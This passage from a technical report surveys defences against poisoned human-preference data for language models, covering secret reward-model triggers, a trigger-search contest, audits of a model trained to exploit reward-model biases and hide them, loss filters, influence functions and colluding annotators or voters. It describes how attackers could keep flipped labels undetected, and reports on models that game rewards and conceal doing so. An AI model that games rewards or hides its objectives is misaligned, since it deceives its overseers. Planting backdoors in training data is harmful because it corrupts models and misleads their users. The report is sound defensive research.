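This approach could still find a trigger nobody has named. In the Anthropic collection, the same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, so a lone attacker's trigger would appear in only one group's data. The other group's reward model would treat it as a meaningless string. If the developer ran both models over all the training prompts, their disagreements should cluster on the prompts that contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, which would prevent a lone attacker from both planting a trigger and ranking the answers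 to it.

### Searching for a secret trigger

A developer can list medicines, companies and political subjects in advance, or group existing prompts by subject, but can't list every possible secret trigger because a trigger can be any string. Rando and Tramèr trained reward models with six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and a jumble of digits and punctuation, and all of them worked.

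Trying every one-token trigger would be feasible. Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens, and even with a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, each token needs only 30 comparisons. The same 30 labelled pairs can be reused for every token, so the search takes about 1.9 million scores and no new labels. Two-token triggers have about a billion combinations, which would take roughly 100 billion scores. Five-token triggers have about 3 × 10²² combinations, too many to search exhaustively.

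Search methods therefore have to find promising tokens without trying every combination. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest to do this in *Competition Report*. They trained five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models using Rando and Tramèr's attack, with a different trigger for each. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the model's answers as harmful as possible.

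The contestants had far more help than a developer normally has. They had the models, 42,000 comparisons and a clean reward model for measuring harmfulness. They knew that each model had a trigger and what the trigger did. The organisers also told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The poisoning rate was 25%, or about 10,500 comparisons, which is five times the rate at which the attack starts to work.

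Of the 12 valid entries, the best achieved 91% of the planted triggers' total effect on the reward score, the second 84% and the third 65%. Five entries achieved less than a quarter. One contestant, Krystof Mitka, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

The two best entries compared the models with one another. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, and training on a trigger changes the numbers for the trigger's tokens by an unusually large amount. For each model, the winning team kept only the tokens that were among the 1,000 most different in all four comparisons with the other models. For four of the five models, this left between 33 and 62 candidates out of about 32,000. Even 62 candidates form fewer than a billion five-token strings, which the team could search by changing one token at a time and keeping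 changes that made the answers more harmful.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a developer is unlikely to have several otherwise identical models trained on differently poisoned data. Training models on feedback from separate groups of annotators might allow similar comparisons, though nobody in the contest tested that. Without comparing such models, the third-placed team looked for strings that made harmful answers more probable, using sample answers from a model that Rando and Tramèr had already poisoned.

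Finding a string that makes a model give harmful answers doesn't prove that somebody planted it. On one model, the winning team's string made answers more harmful than the real trigger did, although the two had no tokens in common. Any such string is worth finding for a developer who wants to block harmful answers, but it may mislead one who wants to know whether the data was corrupted.

### Looking inside the reward model

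*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests whether a trigger changes a reward model's internal activity in a recognisable way. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites this activity as a list of 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. They calculated how much each feature differed between the two answers in each pair, then trained a small classifier on these differences to tell pairs with a reversed ranking from ordinary ones.

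On HH-RLHF pairs with the trigger, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time. An identical classifier that used the model's internal activity directly was right 54.3% of the time, close to guessing. The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, where the first classifier was right 99.3% of the time and the second 88.7%.

However, the researchers trained the classifier on examples containing the same trigger, so the result shows only that it can recognise a known trigger. A developer who knew the trigger could simply search prompts for the word. The researchers also trained one classifier on a mixture of triggers, paraphrases and added phrases. It was right 93.6% of the time, but that mixture also included the same trigger.

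The study tested unfamiliar versions of its other edits on a reward model without a planted trigger. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the appended phrases were new and from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases. The study did not test a new trigger in the same way, although that test would matter most for this purpose.

False alarms would also be a problem if triggers were rare. Suppose one pair in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the classifier mislabels 7.3% of pairs with triggers and 7.3% of pairs without them. It would then produce about 73 false alarms for every triggered pair.

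The features may be more useful for repair. When the researchers suppressed the 200 features that the trigger raised most, the reward model again ranked 95.1% of the reversed pairs correctly and kept 95.6% of its correct rankings on ordinary pairs. Suppressing 200 random features restored only 14.1%. The trigger evidently acts through a fairly small set of features, so a developer might look for features that are almost always inactive but have a large effect on scores. This experiment doesn't test that method, which would be new.

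### Auditing for an unknown objective

In the hardest case, the developer doesn't know whether the fault involves a topic, a trait or a trigger. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked four teams to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places, and then trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. They didn't flip preference labels to hide the objective, so the exercise is better evidence about searching for an unknown fault than about detecting corrupted comparisons.

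Conversation alone can fail in such an audit. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. An automated questioner could at first get it to reveal its biases, but after the researchers trained it to resist, its confession rate dropped to nearly zero. Asking the model to continue the user's side of the conversation, or a text about the assistant, had occasionally revealed the original model's biases but no longer worked.

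A sparse autoencoder gave the team a better lead. One of its 20 most active features responded to several unrelated biases, including the decimals and the film recommendations. The team knew what they were looking for when they found it, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who did not.

Tests on a wider range of models give less reason to rely on such features. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. A tool that generated many varied openings for the model to continue raised this to 58.0%, but sparse autoencoders helped little. Much of the gain from the first tool came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The gain largely disappeared on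 models trained on examples of the behaviour and then trained more strongly to hide it. The agent easily found behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery, but it would have far fewer chances to detect an omission about one medicine.

A developer usually also has the model from before preference training, and comparing it with the trained model can suggest where to look. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran a trained model and its predecessor on ordinary text and listed the tokens whose scores had risen most. On a model with the 52 planted biases, the list contained words related to about a third of them, without the model being asked about any of them. The method needs the models' scores for every possible next token but not their internal activity. Because it lists words that have become more likely, it would be better at finding a planted company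 name than a missing warning. It has not been tried on targeted label flips in these experiments.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams in the original audit found the hidden objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to that data failed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents succeeded mainly because of the interpretability tools and the data search. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

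## Finding the corrupted comparisons in the data

A developer who suspects that somebody has corrupted the training data can try to find and remove the bad comparisons. The usual method is to train a reward model on all the data and drop the comparisons with the highest loss. This suits randomly flipped labels, because the model learns the pattern that most similar comparisons share, and a flipped label contradicts that pattern.

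Suppose a topic has 100 comparisons in which every honest label favours the answer with a warning, and 10 of the labels are flipped at random. A reward model that fits the resulting 90 to 10 split gives the answer with the warning a 90% chance of winning. The loss is then 0.11 on each honest label and 2.30 on each flipped one, so dropping the ten comparisons with the highest loss removes exactly the flipped ones.

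If an attacker flips 90 of the 100 instead, the model learns, with the same confidence, to prefer the answer without the warning. The 10 honest labels now have a loss of 2.30, so the filter discards them. This makes the attack stronger, because only the 90 flipped labels remain. Some methods flip the worst-fitting labels instead of dropping them, and all 100 labels would then favour the answer without the warning.

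The filter starts to help the attacker once more than half of the labels on the topic oppose the warning. With 16% honest disagreement, 84 of the 100 labels initially favour the warning, so 34 flips produce a tie. It may take more flips to corrupt a model that has learned from other topics to favour warnings. A secret trigger is worse for the developer, because no honest labels contradict the attacker's.

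A smaller attack can be hard to detect from losses, because many honest labels that go against the majority view have losses as high as those of the flipped labels. An attacker can lower the losses further by flipping comparisons in which the two responses are nearly tied, as RankPoison does. Reading every suspicious item is rarely practical, as Pan and colleagues' count of flagged items in HH-RLHF suggests.

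Pan and colleagues criticise loss filters for assuming that errors are equally common everywhere. Their method leaves out items whose labels clash with those of similar texts. It was built for honest errors that vary with the example. If an attacker flipped most labels on a topic, the similar texts would carry the attacker's labels too. Yang and colleagues observe that work on noisy preferences typically assumes random corruption rather than an attacker who selects comparisons.

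### Ensembles and outside judges

Averaging over several reward models makes the loss filter less sensitive to the randomness of a single training run. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. They called the average margin across the ten models the "preference strength" of a comparison. It was negative for about a quarter of the training comparisons, which means that the models' average score was higher for the response labeled as worse, even though they had been trained on those labels.

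The preference-strength score tracked label quality. The team sorted held-out comparisons by score and asked GPT-4 to label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label in 95.6% of the 500 highest-scoring comparisons, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 lowest-scoring. Reward models trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth of the training data did worse than guessing, and flipping the labels in that fifth improved the models.

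The team designed the method for ordinary annotation errors and did not test it on targeted corruption. Ten models trained on the same data will all learn any consistent error in it. On the topic with 90 flips, all ten would probably prefer the answer without the warning, and the method would wrongly flip the 10 honest labels.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. For each method, they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data and scored the trained model's answers with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores for three ways of finding bad labels, each with two ways of treating them. The ensemble here had eight models.

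| Who judges the labels | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Ensemble trained on the same data | Drop | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o | Drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six public reward models | Drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
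| | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Dropping suspect comparisons usually worked better than flipping their labels, and a committee of six public reward models did best at finding them. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that this committee had rejected and found many vague prompts, such as a bare greeting, to which both answers were generic or made up. Flipping a label doesn't help when both answers are poor, and it introduces an error when the label was already right, as some of the rejected ones were.

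The ensemble's results are slightly overstated, because Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data and reported the best result. They added no targeted flips to the data. They also had no way of knowing which labels were wrong, so they could not count the errors each method caught or the correct labels it removed.

The committee still has an advantage over the ensemble because its members did not learn from the dataset they were judging. An attacker who reverses the labels on a topic in that dataset therefore doesn't reverse the judges' preferences. If the judges favor the warning, they will reject the 90 flipped labels and keep the 10 honest ones. This protection is weaker if the judges were trained on the same public data or if the warning doesn't affect their judgments.

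*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tests margin scores directly on deliberate corruption in image generation. It describes an attack that alters images in preference pairs, and measures how many poisoned pairs each detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Flagging the pairs with the lowest margins caught 1.1% of the poisoned pairs, no better than chance. The best detector tested, which measured how far the preferred image lay from the bulk of the clean data, caught 6.4%. In a dataset of 40,000 comparisons with 200 poisoned, it would find about 13 of the poisoned comparisons and wrongly flag 398 clean ones.

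### Working backwards from a trusted result

Influence functions start from a result that the developer cares about and estimate which training comparisons made it better or worse. The developer first collects a small set of comparisons with trusted labels. For each training comparison i, the method then estimates how the loss on the trusted set would change if that comparison counted slightly more:

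influence = −g · H⁻¹gᵢ

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on comparison i. The matrix H describes how much each change to the parameters would raise the loss on the full training data. A positive influence means training on the comparison makes the model worse on the trusted set.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on two datasets in which the flips all favoured one kind of answer. In the first, they flipped 6.56% of 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (about 980) to favour longer answers. In the second, they flipped 4.17% (about 630) to favour flattering or overly agreeable ones. The trusted sets contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was short and 171 in which it was helpful without flattery.

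A detector's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean comparison, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, while the other scoring methods reached about 0.6. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also caught more flips than GPT-4o, by about 5 percentage points for length and 15 for flattery.

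This is targeted corruption as this report uses the term, although the team meant to imitate biased annotators rather than an attacker. Both targets were broad traits, so the experiment does not show how well influence functions find flips confined to one medicine or one trigger.

The method also found errors that nobody had planted. The team ran it on the original HH-RLHF labels with the trusted set of short answers. People checked the 100 comparisons it ranked as most harmful and judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

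The trusted set has to include examples that the corruption affects, because influence measures harm only to the examples in the set. In the medicine example, the flips change the weight on one feature, whether an answer contains the warning. If no trusted comparison involves that feature, the flips have no influence on the result for the trusted set. Fifty comparisons drawn at random from the dataset would have a 78% chance of including none about the medicine. The set's labels must also be trustworthy. If they came from the corrupted data, the honest comparisons would look harmful instead of the flipped ones.

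The experiments support this. Trusted sets aimed at the bias worked better than a general one, and as few as 50 examples were enough. But a set from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC to 0.62.

Even with the right trusted set, flips can be missed on a topic where most labels are reversed. On the topic with 90 flips, the model already predicts the flipped labels, so each one pushes with a strength of only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for each honest label. The signs are correct, but the flips' scores are one-ninth the size of the honest labels' scores and could be hard to distinguish from those of unrelated comparisons. Measuring influence early in training, before the model has fitted the flips, might avoid this.

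Computation is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Min, Lee and colleagues approximated H and compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence scores then took 92 seconds. A developer could therefore store the compressed gradients and check further topics quickly, as long as somebody supplied trusted labels for each one.

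### Four defences against a single-answer attack

Wu and colleagues tested general-purpose defences on their own attacks, which promote or demote a single item.

- Spectral outlier removal represents each comparison as a list of numbers, with the winning answer first, and removes those that stand out along the main direction of variation.
- High-loss removal trains a model, drops the worst-fitting comparisons and trains again. Wu and colleagues dropped 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker could flip, a number that a real developer would not know.
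- Meta-Sift trains models repeatedly to pick out the data most likely to be clean.
- ALIBI uses differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. It adds random noise to the labels and then estimates the original labels from the noisy ones.

| Task | Spectral outlier removal | High-loss removal | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety answers, 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
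| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Clearly better for two of the three robots |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Some effect, often close to ALIBI's | Limited, but consistently the best |
| Amazon reviews, 10% flipped | Not very effective | Not very effective | Promotion success fell from 100% to about 60%, demotion to about 40% |

The language-model test did not include Meta-Sift because it would have taken too much computation. None of the other three defences made a significant difference in that test, even though the attacker had flipped only about 90 of 30,000 labels. This result also comes from a single training run.

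The near-copies that made this attack so easy probably also protected it. If the attacker flips most of the comparisons that contain some version of the target answer, the flips become the local majority and have low losses, as in the topic with 90 flips. ALIBI limits the effect of each label, but the effects of 90 labels that agree on nearly the same answer can still add up.

### Who supplied each comparison

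Records of who supplied each label give the developer another way to look for corruption, and let them limit in advance how many labels an attacker could corrupt. PKU-SafeRLHF had only 70 annotators, so four of them could supply nearly 6% of the labels. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using many annotators, each labelling a small part of the data.

Random assignment matters as much as the size of the share. In the medicine example, an attacker has to flip 68 of the 168 labels that favour the warning to produce a tie. Annotators who receive comparisons at random can flip only the labels they are assigned, so flipping enough of them would take about 40% of the annotators (68/168), or 28 of 70. Under random assignment, a narrow attack therefore takes almost as large a share of the workforce as a broad one.

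A cap on the work per person raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. If each person may label at most 100 of the 40,000 comparisons, the developer needs at least 400 annotators, and the attacker must control about 160 of them.

Neither measure helps if annotators can choose which comparisons they label. An annotator who writes the prompts can bring up the medicine in every conversation, and one who can skip comparisons can wait for it to appear. For a similar reason, *Leaderboard Hacking* recommends that voting sites stop users from viewing many comparisons without voting.

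### Repeated labels and majority votes

Wu and colleagues also suggest collecting many labels for each comparison and taking the majority vote. The table shows how this would work for the medicine, assuming that colluding annotators always vote against the warning, that honest ones vote against it 16% of the time, and that votes are independent.

| Colluding share of annotators | Verdicts against the warning with one label | With three labels | With five labels |
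|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| 6% | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| 20% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| 50% | 58% | 62% | 65% |

Voting reduces the damage from a small group, but the group still needs a share of only about 40% for a tie. Above that share, voting makes the attack stronger, much as the loss filter does. Collecting five labels per comparison also costs five times as much as collecting one. Even without an attacker, voting cuts a real minority view from 16% of the labels to 3% of the verdicts.

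A developer can improve on a simple majority vote by giving more weight to reliable annotators. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard choice, estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with everyone else's. In simulations for *STABLEVAL* (2026) with up to 40% adversarial annotators, majority voting got much worse while Dawid–Skene kept the lowest error. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) tested random annotators, who are a much easier problem than annotators who coordinate. It replaced all the labels of up to half the annotators with random ones, and the advantage of the weighted methods over a majority vote grew as it corrupted more annotators.

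Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to comparisons in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. They add a competence level for each worker to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate these levels together with the scores. In such a model, a worker who clicks at random has a competence of zero, so their labels don't affect the scores. They report that the method withstands both spammers and adversarial workers.

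An overall reliability score can still miss an annotator who lies about one subject. If 70 annotators share 40,000 comparisons equally, each labels about 570, of which about three concern the medicine. Flipping those three lowers an annotator's expected agreement with a colleague by 0.3 percentage points, which is much less than the 1.9 points or so that it typically varies by chance.

### Annotators who differ on one topic

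Checks on overall agreement are good at catching people who do no work. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, eight workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each post as for Brexit, against it or neither. The project accepted only people with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate, but several workers who labelled many posts had not read them. The researchers compared each worker's labels with the majority of the other seven and removed the work of anyone who matched it less than 25% of the time. If workers were choosing between two options, as in comparison data, this threshold would miss even people who click at random, since they agree with the majority about half the time.

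To catch a targeted attacker, the developer would have to calculate agreement separately for each annotator and topic. An honest annotator votes against the warning 16% of the time, so eight such votes out of eight would be very suspicious, even after a Bonferroni correction for 70 annotators and 1,000 topics. But each annotator sees only about three comparisons on the medicine, which is too few to reveal this pattern. Capping everyone at 100 comparisons limits an attacker's influence, but it also makes detection harder because each annotator then sees at most one comparison on the medicine.

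The developer could instead give every annotator the same eight test comparisons about the medicine, which would take 560 labels. Doing this for 1,000 topics would take 560,000 labels, 14 times as many as the whole training set contains. Like majority voting, the test assumes that most annotators are honest. If colluding accounts outnumber honest annotators on a topic, the honest ones look like the outliers.

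Asking people to repeat comparisons would not expose a consistent attacker. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that preference data usually has no true label to check against and that an honest annotator may disagree with an expert, so they propose monitoring whether annotators agree with themselves. Their model describes annotators who sometimes guess to save effort, and they explicitly do not assume bad intentions. An attacker who always rejects the warning would be perfectly consistent and would score higher on this test than the honest participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who repeated only 68% of their choices.

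An annotator with an unusual but sincere view agrees with others on everything except one subject, and so does an attacker. For example, a group of pharmacists might reject a warning they consider misleading. Removing annotators can therefore change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the least consistent annotators, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. It would be safer to treat a one-topic difference as a reason to read the comparisons and talk to the annotators.

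### Tests on coordinated voters

Researchers have tested checks for dishonest voters mainly for public leaderboards such as LMArena (called Chatbot Arena at the time). Attackers there want to raise one model's rank rather than change a trained model, but they also try to look normal except on their target.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tests whether a user's votes look like those of honest users. The test calculates how probable the user's votes would be for an honest voter, simulates many honest voters, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them have votes as improbable as the user's. It catches attackers who favour their target and vote at random on everything else, but not those who follow the public ranking whenever their target is absent.

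The team then tried publishing a slightly altered ranking. Attackers who copy it repeat its errors, which makes them easier to detect. Larger alterations made detection easier still but gave honest visitors a less accurate ranking. A developer could similarly avoid showing annotators how others voted, so that an attacker has less to imitate.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested similar checks in simulations based on 1.7 million real votes. The attacker also manipulated votes between other models, because each result indirectly affects the target model's rank. The honesty test detected one version of this attack, but when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

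They also tried discarding individual votes that contradicted past results, which is close to a loss filter. The strictest setting discarded every win by a model that was expected to win less than 30% of the time. The attack still raised the target by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest setting. The filter also discards honest votes. If one model wins 71% of honest votes against another, the strictest setting removes the other 29%.

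*Leaderboard Hacking* suggests looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, since an honest voter's choices should have mixed effects. It says this is difficult when a group divides the manipulation among its members or when each voter manipulates only some votes.

Most of these measures do more to raise the cost of an attack than to prevent it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack would cost about $440 without any defences. In one simulation, moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes, but the attacker had to submit 45,000 prompts to meet the target often enough. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, that would require 450 accounts. If the site also rejected repeated prompts, which would cost the attacker an estimated $2.20 per prompt, the attack would cost about $99,000. The team concede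 that an attacker with enough money could still hire many real people whose votes look legitimate.
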